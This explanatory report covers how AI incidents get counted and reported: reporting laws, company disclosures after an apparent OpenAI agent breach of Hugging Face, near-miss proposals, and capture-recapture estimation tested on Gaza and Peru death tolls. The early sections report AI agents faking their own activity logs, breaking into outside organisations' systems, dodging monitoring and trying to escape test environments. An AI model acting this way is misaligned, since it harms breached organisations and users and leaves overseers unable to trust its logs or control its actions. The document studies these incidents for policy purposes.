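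Most of the law's triggers clearly didn't apply, because nobody reported a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The deception trigger is less clear-cut. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The state would also have had to conclude that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Snow didn't say whether his office had considered that. Other officials could plausibly have counted the incident under the same law.

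OpenAI did notify the EU's authorities. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, companies should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, with no minimum death toll or financial loss. But a confidential notification doesn't appear in any count that outsiders can check.

Even with full access, the number of incidents to record isn't obvious. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack, and Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. A regulator interested in victims would record one breach. A researcher studying how often agents misbehave might reasonably record about 700 cases, although agents that coordinate are hardly independent.

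Public knowledge of the case also has gaps that a reporting law could have filled. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but it gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access only to records from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could establish much more about what the agents did than about what the company knew and when.

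California has since used other powers. By early October, the attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena for more details about its models' security, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about how unsafe its products are, according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

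The threshold may change. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both the vetoed bill and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

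### What companies found when they looked

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which a model had got into the systems of real organisations, after someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. An Anthropic manager told the California hearing that no customer data was affected, and that the company had halted the testing and notified the organisations. The three intrusions became public only because another company's accident had prompted the search.

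Meta disclosed its own incidents, and more at OpenAI became public. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which nobody had disclosed before. Snow told the legislators that the incidents known by August had been publicly disclosed voluntarily, not because of a legal duty to report.

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios. Citing unnamed sources, Mills wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months, and that the total could grow well beyond that. If the figure is right, the companies and researchers were investigating at least as many events as the OECD's monitor has collected from the world's press over several years (roughly 19,565 entries).

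The two numbers count very different things, though. The Axios figure covers episodes in which a model did something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard, trying to avoid monitoring or leaving a test environment. It includes both failed and successful attempts, from internal tests and real use. Some of the tests resembled red-teaming, where a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm, and Axios didn't say how many had. Many would not count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition, and a failed attempt inside a secure test may not even count as a hazard.

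Some of the episodes were plainly harmful. In the days before the report, it had emerged that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Episodes "not known to have caused harm" may still have caused some, because the investigations were still under way and the owner of a breached website may not have noticed anything. The evidence supports a few confirmed harms and many events that nobody had fully assessed.

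OpenAI told Axios that it had paused training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had gone more slowly than it would have liked, and called the Hugging Face breach the most severe incident it had seen. Anthropic had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. It had also published results showing that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs, in adversarial experiments where the task was impossible without escaping.

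Sources told Axios that the large companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. At a rate of 1.5%, 700,000 runs would contain about 10,500 escape attempts. The 1.5% comes from tests built to tempt the model, so this isn't an estimate for Anthropic. Anthropic's search for intrusions found about one for every 47,000 logs. A company could therefore report thousands of incidents if it counts attempts, but only a handful if it counts intrusions.

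These discoveries raised the number of known incidents, but the incidents had happened earlier. The German website, for example, was hijacked in May and written about in September. Plotting incidents by disclosure date will show a surge that autumn, at least part of which was due to increased searching rather than more dangerous behaviour.

### What companies tell investors

Securities law provides a longer record of what companies disclose when they decide for themselves whether an event meets a reporting threshold. Companies listed in the United States must disclose certain information if it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined how often AI incidents pass that test. They started with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 to 21 US-listed companies.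 They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident.

The filings specifically identified only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3% (95% confidence interval, 0.4% to 3.3%). For three more, a filing mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For 278, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and in 194 of those cases the language matched only one of the two. For example, a company might warn investors that its chatbots could make errors without mentioning an error that had already made the news. The filings contained no language related to the remaining 22 incidents.

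Money and legal trouble seem to have mattered most in whether companies disclosed an incident. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI, led to a specific disclosure or a mention of legal consequences, perhaps because a false claim can reach millions of people and cost the company that spread it almost nothing.

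The search method doesn't seem to explain the low figure. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a disclosure and found nothing that their keyword search had missed. With a sample of 40, they can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%, but even that would leave roughly nine in ten incidents undisclosed. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similarly low rate, under 2%, in a larger set of incidents.

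The 1.3% disclosure rate covers only incidents that had attracted enough publicity to enter AIID, so it leaves out failures that stayed inside a company. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents in the sample. The study does not show that anyone broke the law, because many of the incidents may have been immaterial to investors and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. The authors contrast this with cybersecurity, where listed companies must report material incidents under a dedicated item of the current-report form.

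### Near misses and internal use

Reporting rules that cover only catastrophes produce poor statistics because catastrophes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one near miss in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe. A developer with 100 near misses a year then has about a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe that year, and a developer with ten has about a 99% chance. The regulator will probably receive no reports from either company that year, although one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Reports of near misses would reveal the difference within a year, provided both companies looked equally hard for them.

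Near misses can also teach engineers what to fix before anyone gets hurt. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They treat the level of harm that triggers a report as a basic design choice, along with who reports, whether they can remain anonymous and what happens after a report. A system can require reports above a set level of harm and accept voluntary reports of lesser events. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a similar combination, with a third channel for the public. It noted that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

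The case for including internal use is that the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three intrusions all began in companies' own tests. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to a provision quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But those summaries describe what a company thinks could happen, and the law doesn't require them to list what went wrong.

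GovAI makes seven proposals for closing these gaps. Two would extend the law to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Two more would require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it, and specify which data developers must preserve. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests a trial of safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that come forward. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Finally, developers would have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they made them and that the rest of the industry learned the lessons.

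A wider duty to report would affect a count most directly, but it could fail without the proposals on evidence. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. If a breached company can't tell whose agent was responsible, and the developer has deleted its logs, even the broadest duty to report won't produce a usable record.

The most obvious objection is that trivial reports would overwhelm regulators. If every episode in the Axios story were reportable, two companies might file tens of thousands of reports in a few months. At half an hour each, 20,000 reports would take one official 10,000 hours, or about five working years, and the official could easily overlook another incident like the one at Hugging Face among thousands of failed attempts to leave a test environment. NHTSA's order offers a partial solution. Companies report serious crashes within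 days but minor driverless ones in monthly batches. AI developers could likewise report actual intrusions at once and add a table of failed attempts to their quarterly summaries.

The cost of reporting is also a fair concern, because somebody has to search the logs, judge borderline cases and write the reports. The largest developers can probably afford this, and Anthropic searched its 141,000 logs without a legal order. A small company that deploys someone else's model may have neither the staff nor the access to do the same. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and common standards for what a report should contain. They argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable without such standards.

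Liability is harder to deal with. A frank account of a near miss could become evidence in a lawsuit, and other companies may have noticed that California sued OpenAI after the company publicly accepted that its models were responsible for the breach. Matias and Zhang write that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. A safe harbour could reduce that incentive, but one that is too generous could let a company escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it promptly. One compromise would be to protect the report from use in court while leaving the company liable for the harm. Victims could still sue but would need other evidence to prove their case.

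A near-miss count also depends heavily on how hard a company looks. If regulators or journalists treat a high count as proof that a company is dangerous, a developer's safest strategy is to search less. Requiring companies to state how many runs they searched, and how, would make the counts fairer to compare. "Three intrusions in 141,000 logs" is more informative than "three incidents", and a company that reports none after checking 500 logs has not shown that its models are safer.

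## Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Press trackers, regulators and companies each hold an incomplete list of AI incidents. When two lists cover the same kind of event, the number of incidents on both can be used to estimate how many are on neither. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture, because biologists first used it on animals they caught, marked, released and tried to catch again. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the formula to Petersen, who used it in 1896 for fish migrating between the German Sea and the Limfjord in Denmark, and to Lincoln, who reached it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. Epidemiologists later adopted it, partly to judge how complete their medical databases were.

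### The two-list formula

Suppose that, for one year, tracker A lists 400 incidents, tracker B lists 500, and 100 incidents are on both. Together they list 800 different incidents: 300 on A alone, 400 on B alone and 100 on both.

An analyst can use B's list to measure how thorough A is. A has 100 of B's 500 incidents, or 20%. If B's incidents are no easier for A to find than any others, A has found about 20% of all incidents. Since A holds 400, the total must be about 400 / 0.20 = 2,000. With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number of incidents they share, the same calculation reads:

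N = n1 × n2 / m

Subtracting the 800 known incidents from 2,000 leaves an estimated 1,200 that neither tracker lists. According to *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021), a larger overlap between lists suggests that they have covered more of the population.

The formula breaks down when the lists share nothing, because it then divides by zero. In 1951 Chapman published a version that avoids this problem, which *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017) sets beside the original:

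N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the invented trackers, Chapman's version gives 1,988 instead of 2,000, but the correction is much larger when the lists are short. If one list has 40 incidents, the other has 50 and they share one, the original formula gives 2,000 and Chapman's gives about 1,045. Neither figure is very reliable, because finding a second shared incident would cut the original estimate to 1,000.

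The standard 95% confidence interval around Chapman's estimate of 1,988 runs from roughly 1,690 to 2,290. This interval accounts only for chance variation in which incidents appear on both lists. It is valid only if the method's assumptions hold, and a failed assumption can shift the estimate much further than chance does.

### Four assumptions, broken one at a time

The method assumes a fixed population, meaning that both lists draw on the same set of incidents. This assumption can fail if the lists cover different periods. If half of A's 400 incidents happened in a year that B doesn't cover, only the other 200 belong in the calculation. With 500 incidents in B and 100 on both lists, the estimate for B's year is 200 × 500 / 100 = 1,000.

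Filtering two trackers to the same year doesn't solve this, because trackers often date an incident by when it was publicized. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the database date with the date the harm began wherever they knew both. The database date was a median of 117 days later, and at least 485 days later for a quarter of the incidents. A harm from autumn 2024 could therefore appear under 2024 in one tracker and under 2025 or 2026 in another.

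The estimate depends on **correct record linkage**, which means identifying which entries on the two lists describe the same event. If the analyst overlooks 20 of the 100 true matches, only 5% of A's entries, m falls to 80 and the estimate rises by 25%, to 2,500. If the analyst instead accepts 20 false matches, m rises to 120 and the estimate falls to 1,667.

Repeats within one list also distort the estimate. If 80 of A's 400 entries repeat other entries on A, the list holds only 320 incidents, and the estimate should be 1,600.

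The two lists must be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. The usual measure of this is the odds ratio, which compares an incident's odds of being on A when it is on B with its odds of being on A when it isn't. Of B's 500 incidents, 100 are on A and 400 are not, so the odds are 1 to 4. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) derives the two-list formula by setting the odds ratio to 1, which means the same odds apply to the incidents that B missed. Since 300 of those are on A, another 1,200 must be on neither list.

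Now suppose the true odds ratio is 3, perhaps because B's contributors read A. An incident that is not on B then has a third of the odds of being on A that an incident on B has, or 1 to 12. The 300 incidents on A alone therefore imply 3,600 on neither list, and the total becomes 4,400. The odds ratio can also be below 1, which lowers the total, for instance if B's editors concentrate on subjects that A neglects.

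| Odds ratio between the lists | Known incidents | Unseen incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 800 | 3,600 | 4,400 |

At least one of the two lists has to give every incident the same chance of inclusion. If list A includes each incident with a probability of 20%, it will include about 20% of the incidents on list B, however B's editors choose them. But if both lists are more likely to include the same incidents, they are dependent, even if their editors have never heard of each other.

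In an invented population of 2,000 incidents, half are dramatic and half are obscure. List A includes 36% of the dramatic ones and 4% of the obscure ones, and list B includes 45% and 5%. The lists again hold 400 and 500 incidents, but they now share 164, so the formula gives about 1,220, which is nearly 800 too few.

An analyst who can tell dramatic incidents from obscure ones can estimate each group separately. This gives the correct totals of 360 × 450 / 162 = 1,000 dramatic incidents and 40 × 50 / 2 = 1,000 obscure ones. But the estimate for the obscure group depends on only two incidents that appear on both lists. If by chance there had been one, the formula would have given 2,000, and if there had been four, it would have given 500.

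The quality of the second list can matter more than the statistical method. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested estimates on AI agents whose true number of actions was known. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs scored when the estimate included an independent list, and in 10 of the 277 when it did not.

### What a third list adds

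Two lists don't provide enough data to test whether they are dependent. They supply three numbers: the incidents on both lists, on A alone and on B alone. The formula also has three unknowns, the total and the share of it that each list caught, so it can always fit the three numbers exactly. A total of 4,400 with an odds ratio of 3 fits them as well as a total of 2,000 with an odds ratio of 1, so no statistical test on the 800 known incidents can distinguish the two. The analyst has to choose between them using knowledge of how people compiled the lists.

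A third list supplies some of the missing evidence. Suppose that the true total is 4,400, that A and B have an odds ratio of 3, and that an unrelated list C catches one incident in ten. C then holds 440 incidents. The invented counts look like this:

| | On C | Not on C |
|---|---|---|
| On both A and B | 10 | 90 |
| On A but not B | 30 | 270 |
| On B but not A | 40 | 360 |
| On neither A nor B | 360 | unknown |

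A and B both missed the 360 incidents that are only on C, so the analyst has all four counts for C's incidents and can calculate the odds ratio between A and B directly: (10 × 360) / (30 × 40) = 3. Applying that ratio to the incidents not on C gives 3 × 270 × 360 / 90 = 3,240 unseen incidents. Adding the 1,160 incidents on at least one list gives 4,400, the correct total.

Researchers usually do this with a log-linear model, which treats the logarithm of the expected number in each cell of such a table as a sum of terms. One term sets the overall level, one for each list reflects how many incidents that list includes, and one for each pair of lists reflects how strongly being on one list is associated with being on the other. The two-list formula is the simplest case, with no pair term.

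The remaining assumption is that A and B are related in the same way among the incidents C missed as among those it caught. Nobody can check this, because there is no data on incidents missing from every list. If the odds ratio outside C were 6, there would be 6,480 unseen incidents and 7,640 in total, but the known numbers in the table would not change.

With three lists, the model has eight terms but only seven known cells. Those cells are enough to estimate the overall level, one term for each list and one for each pair of lists, but the term for the interaction among all three has to be set to zero. A fourth list makes it possible to estimate the three-way terms, but then the four-way term has to be set to zero. However many lists there are, the model has one more term than there are known cells.

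Adding lists also divides the incidents among more combinations of lists, leaving fewer in each. The estimate of 3,240 unseen incidents depends heavily on the ten incidents that all three lists share. By chance, that number could easily have been 7 or 13, which would have given an estimate of 2,268 or 4,212. Analysts often make the estimate more stable by leaving out pair terms that don't seem to improve the fit. With three lists, there are eight possible combinations of pair terms, and models that fit the known cells about equally well can give very different totals. An analyst who publishes only the preferred model's interval leaves out much of that uncertainty.

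### When the result is a lower bound

Sometimes a minimum is more useful than a shaky best guess. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies related methods to machine learning, cites a lower bound that Chao published in 1984 for the number of species missing from a sample. The bound uses only the number of incidents that appear on exactly one list (f1) and on exactly two (f2). With k lists, it is:

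unseen incidents ≥ ((k − 1) / k) × f1² / (2 × f2)

If most incidents appear on one list and few appear on two, the people compiling the lists are still mostly finding new ones, so many probably remain unlisted. In the three-list example, 990 incidents are on exactly one list and 160 are on exactly two. The lower bound on unseen incidents is therefore (2/3) × 990² / 320, or about 2,042. Adding the 1,160 known incidents gives a minimum total of about 3,200, which is below the true total of 4,400.

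If every incident is equally easy to find, the expression equals the number of unseen incidents, apart from chance variation. If some are harder to find than others, the harder ones make up a larger share of the unseen, and the expression gives too low a number. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound also holds if some incidents could never appear on any list, since they add to the true total without changing f1 or f2.

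The bound assumes that, for any given incident, each list has about the same chance of including it, and that its inclusion on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on another. If being on one list makes an incident less likely to be on another, the result can exceed the true total. Overlooked matches can also make the result too high, because each one counts an incident found twice as two incidents found once. If the analyst overlooked 60 of the 160 matches in the example, the estimated minimum would be about 5,330, well above the true total of 4,400.

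The two-list estimate can also serve as a rough minimum. If the lists tend to catch the same incidents and the matching is sound, the true total is probably above 2,000. The estimate could still be too high by chance, so the lower end of its confidence interval is a safer minimum.

### Why the AI trackers are poor candidates

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on capture-recapture among the epidemiological work behind their framework, but they base their estimates on surveys, usage figures and other indirect data.

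Researchers have pooled the three main trackers, but not in a way that supports the calculation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 1,200 entries from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, AIM, without removing duplicates between trackers. Allmendinger and colleagues did merge duplicates, and report 2,872 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from AIM. Those two figures can't be used as n1 and n2, because the 6,129 excludes the AIM records that were merged into an AIID or AIAAIC incident, so the two groups cannot overlap.

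Even with a good count of the overlap, the trackers would violate the assumptions in several ways. They depend on many of the same newspapers. Mengesha and colleagues judge that AIID and AIM probably share a substantial number of sources. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that AIID's most common sources in data from May 2024 were *The Guardian* with 143 reports, *The Verge* with 95 and *The New York Times* with 94. AIM takes its articles from what the OECD calls reputable international news outlets. A failure reported in *The Guardian* has a fair chance of reaching all three trackers, while one that no newspaper covers has almost no chance of reaching any. The odds ratio between trackers is therefore probably well above 1, which makes the estimate too low.

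Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents then in AIID. These incidents are on both lists because one tracker passed them to the other, but the formula assumes that each list found its incidents independently. If 25 of the 100 shared incidents in the invented example had reached B that way, removing them from B would raise the estimate from 2,000 to 400 × 475 / 75, or about 2,530. That correction is probably too large, because B's contributors would have found some of the 25 anyway.

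Differences in definition push the estimate the other way. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AIAAIC accepts events that could cause harm as well as those that do. Its entries include one about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images and another about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene point out that the journal case doesn't meet the OECD's definition of an incident. If 100 of B's 500 entries don't meet A's definition, they cannot appear on both lists. The correct estimate for incidents that meet both definitions is then 400 × 400 / 100 = 1,600.

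AIM also inflates the total by opening new entries for later stages of the same story. Grouping incidents into one entry makes lists hard to match. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a database of failures by AI agents, gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. If another tracker listed each victim separately, its entries would match that record many times or not at all, depending on the analyst's matching rule. The paper warns that none of its counts estimates how often such failures occur.

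Matching the trackers' entries is difficult too. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of child-related incidents, the AIM records had full dates but those from AIAAIC and AIID had only a year. Agarwal and Nene found just six comparable fields between AIID and AIAAIC.

To get around such problems, Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an AIID identifier or a link to the same article. They then grouped the remaining records that had similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and had a language model decide which described the same incident. They told the model to keep records apart when the match was uncertain, because a wrong merge deletes an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but in a capture-recapture estimate it would lower m and raise the total.

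The most reliable way to match entries from two trackers is to find that both are based on the same article. But a shared article also suggests that the trackers learned of the incident from the same place, so the most certain matches often give the least support for treating the trackers as independent.

Shared sources and copied entries lower the estimate, while mismatched definitions, split events and overlooked matches raise it. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which group is larger, so a total calculated from AIID and AIM today would not be reliable even as a lower bound.

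Even without these problems, the estimate would leave out some harms. The formula estimates how many incidents are missing from the lists but could have appeared on them, which for the three trackers means incidents that a journalist might have written about. Borrowers whom a biased credit model penalises without their knowledge have no realistic chance of appearing in any press-based tracker. AIAAIC also defines an incident as an event that becomes public, so its editors would exclude a harm that never becomes public even if they knew about it.

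The number of victims has to be estimated separately from the number of incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses incidents as its unit, with a number of deaths recorded for each, and estimates the number of unseen incidents and the deaths in them as separate unknowns. An AI estimate would need the same treatment, because a scam with 20,000 victims is much more likely to make the news than a scam with one. Multiplying the number of unseen incidents by the average number of victims in the known ones would probably give far too many victims.

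### An aviation corpus that absorbed its own check

A large database of aircraft accidents shows how a project can lose the independent lists it needs. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) combined records from 128 sources, most of them official investigators and reporting systems, into 279,485 occurrences. In an earlier design, Kolomiiets planned to check the corpus against two worldwide compilations, from the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives and the Aviation Safety Network. Capture-recapture would then have estimated how many events all three had missed.

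The project then imported both compilations as sources. The Archives are now the main source for 34,754 occurrences (12.4%) and the Network for another 21,242 (7.6%). Every accident imported from the Archives is also in the corpus, so the overlap between the two would reflect the import rather than how many accidents each would have found alone, and so Kolomiiets dropped the estimate. He explains that a log-linear model could not fix this, because it can allow for dependence between separate lists but can't separate a list from a corpus that contains it.

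AI researchers could easily repeat this mistake. If they compared AIID with the merged collection of 9,001 incidents, they would find almost all of AIID's incidents in the collection, because many of the collection's entries came from AIID. Comparing AIID with MIT's tracker would be just as circular, because the tracker reuses AIID's reports. If a merged collection records which tracker supplied each entry, an analyst can rebuild the original lists, but those lists may still draw on the same source. For example, the two aviation compilations rewrite the same official reports.

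The corpus also provides a rare measurement of matching errors. Aviation is an unusually easy field for matching, because the date, registration mark, aircraft type and location together almost identify an event. Even so, Kolomiiets had to abandon a rule that matched records by operator and date, because it merged separate accidents that one operator had on the same day. A deliberately difficult sample contained four false matches. One combined the records of two C-47 transport planes that the same air force lost on the same day, with the same number of deaths, one in Indiana and the other in Burma. Matching also missed duplicates of one event, which had been in the corpus three times, with its deaths counted each time.

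After tightening the rules, Kolomiiets drew 60 pairs at random from the 3,441 that the scoring software had merged automatically and found no errors. With that sample size, the true rate of false merges could still be as high as 6%. He did not measure how many true matches the software missed, and missed matches inflate a capture-recapture total. Matching AI incidents is likely to be even harder, because chatbot conversations and loan refusals have no public registration marks.

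### Lists that could work

A better estimate would start from lists that record incidents independently of the press and of each other. Hospital records, insurance claims, court files and AI companies' own logs are the most promising, although each has gaps. Hospitals treat people whose injuries never make the news, but a doctor treating a patient for self-harm may not ask about chatbots. Insurers learn about crashes and some kinds of fraud, but only from people with a policy. Courts hear from people who can afford to sue or can find a lawyer to take the case. An AI company can log a dangerous conversation even if the user never complains, but it usually doesn't learn what the user did next.

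Being on some of these lists makes a person more likely to be on others, so comparing those lists would give too low a total. For example, an injured cyclist may go to hospital, send the bill to an insurer and later sue the company that operated the car. A company's chat logs and a hospital's admissions are less closely connected, because neither organisation normally notifies the other. But matching them requires identifying individual patients, which raises privacy problems.

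It would be easier to start with a narrow subject, such as crashes in which a driverless taxi injured someone in one state in one year. Each crash has a time and a place, and the operator has to report it to the road safety agency whether or not a journalist notices. Emergency departments and insurers could supply two more lists. A press tracker would be a worse choice because reporters can find stories in the published crash reports.

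Press trackers and mandatory reports can differ considerably, even for a subject as well covered as driverless cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used AIID alone to divide the history of autonomous vehicle incidents into phases, then compared the result with the reports that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This doesn't establish that the two lists are independent, because they could contain many of the same crashes and still rise and fall at different times.

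A single company could also keep two lists of its own, one of alerts from automated monitors and one of reports from staff and customers. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Comparing the two lists might show how many failures both had missed. This works only if people keep filing reports after an alert has gone off. If they stop because the problem is already being handled, few incidents will appear on both lists, and the estimate will be too high.

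Lack of access to incident data is a more basic obstacle. The AI Incident Database's founders hoped that companies and governments would collect this data and share it. According to a note on the database's blog, this has not happened as they had hoped after eight years, although companies are in many ways best placed to collect the data.

Trackers can still use the method to estimate how many reported incidents their own editors have missed. Reviewers of medical literature do something similar to decide when they have searched enough, according to *Estimating Omissions from Searches*. Suppose two editors separately search the same newspapers for AI incidents. One finds 12, the other finds 10, and 8 incidents are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 15, of which the editors have found 14, so searching those newspapers further would probably find very little. The editors would have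 to avoid sharing notes, and both could still miss incidents that are hard to recognise.

A regulator with the power to inspect records could create a list by random sampling. If reviewers examine a random selection of a lender's decisions, every wrongful refusal has the same chance of selection, whether the borrower complained or never suspected the credit model. This satisfies the equal-chances assumption, provided the reviewers can recognise a wrongful refusal. The regulator could then check how many of the wrongful refusals in the sample had also led to a complaint.

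## How overlap estimates compare with later evidence

Evidence on how reliable overlap estimates are has to come from fields other than AI. Checks are rare even there, because people use the method when nobody knows the true total. However, researchers later collected new data on war deaths in Gaza and Peru. Researchers have also reanalyzed in detail estimates of modern slavery in the United Kingdom and drug use in England.

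### Deaths in Gaza

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 64,260 people died of injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The estimate used the Palestinian Ministry of Health's hospital lists, an online survey by the ministry, and obituaries on social media, and averaged several models that each allowed for different links between the lists.

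The ministry had counted 37,877 deaths in that period, 41% fewer than the estimate. The Lancet reversed the comparison in its press release, *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, and described the estimate as 41% higher than the count. It is about 70% higher. Scaling up the official count by 41% would give about 53,400 deaths, which is below the lower end of the confidence interval.

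A later household survey provided a check that didn't rely on any of the three lists. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) sent interviewers to 2,000 households around New Year 2025. One adult in each named everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023 and reported what had happened to them. Of 9,729 people, 393 had died violently. Weighting the sample to represent the whole population gives an estimate of 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025 (63,600 to 86,800), compared with an official count of 49,090.

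The two estimates cover about nine and fifteen months, so their totals aren't directly comparable, but the shares of deaths that the ministry recorded are. The share was 59% in the overlap estimate and 65% in the survey. If the ministry had recorded 65% of deaths throughout, the total at the end of June would have been about 58,000, which is within the overlap estimate's interval.

Subtracting one estimate from the other leaves about 10,900 deaths for the six months after June, but the ministry's count rose by about 11,200 in that period. If both figures were exact, the ministry would have recorded more deaths than occurred. It may have been adding earlier deaths late, or the overlap estimate may be somewhat high, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

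The survey has weaknesses too. Interviewers couldn't reach Rafah, Gaza City or the north, and no one could report on a household without survivors. The survey's main total also treats an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. These problems probably make that total too low. But one interview team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and leaving out its data lowers the estimate to 64,100, which is still well above the official count.

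The official count therefore looks like a sound minimum. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reports that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting, although some critics had suspected the ministry of inflating the count.

The overlap method got the direction and rough size of the undercount right, but its interval was probably too narrow. Spagat and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals of the plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. When the overlap study came out, Spagat said in comments the NZ Herald published that it convinced him the true number was higher, but the figure was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested.

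Two of the three Gaza lists came from the same ministry, which weakens the case for treating them as independent, although one collected deaths through hospitals and the other through an online survey. The main AI trackers have separate owners, but using many of the same newspapers makes them less independent. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* describes a similar difficulty with two lists of dead protesters, one kept by a doctors' union and the other by a volunteer project. Both groups consulted social media, so the researchers could not fully establish that the lists were independent.

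A household survey could check an overlap estimate of a common AI harm, such as fraud with cloned voices, but it would be much less useful for rare harms. In the Gaza survey, violent deaths affected about 4% of the people in the sample. If an AI harm affected one person in 10,000, a survey of the same size would find about one case on average.

### Peru's truth commission

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated the conflict of 1980 to 2000 between the state and the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path. Patrick Ball and three co-authors estimated the number of victims for the commission's 2003 report, using the method described in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019). The data came from the commission, the national ombudsman, the Red Cross and three human rights organisations. A team of 18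 matched the records and found 21,951 different victims. The estimated total was 69,280 (61,007 to 77,551), more than three times as many.

Most of the lists recorded few killings by Shining Path. One human rights organisation had recorded 2,933 killings by the state and only 78 by Shining Path. The commission's own list held 9,034 of the 9,336 documented Shining Path killings, so there was very little overlap from which to estimate the rest. The analysts instead estimated the killings by both sides together and subtracted a separate estimate of the state's killings, which gave 31,331 killings by Shining Path. They also pooled the four smallest lists, which left three.

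Rendon (2019), in *Capturing Correctly*, objected to the subtraction and estimated Shining Path's killings directly. That was possible in only nine of the 58 regional groups, so Rendon extrapolated to the rest. Rendon estimated a total of about 48,000 killings, with a much larger share attributed to the state and 18,341 (15,637 to 21,045) attributed to Shining Path.

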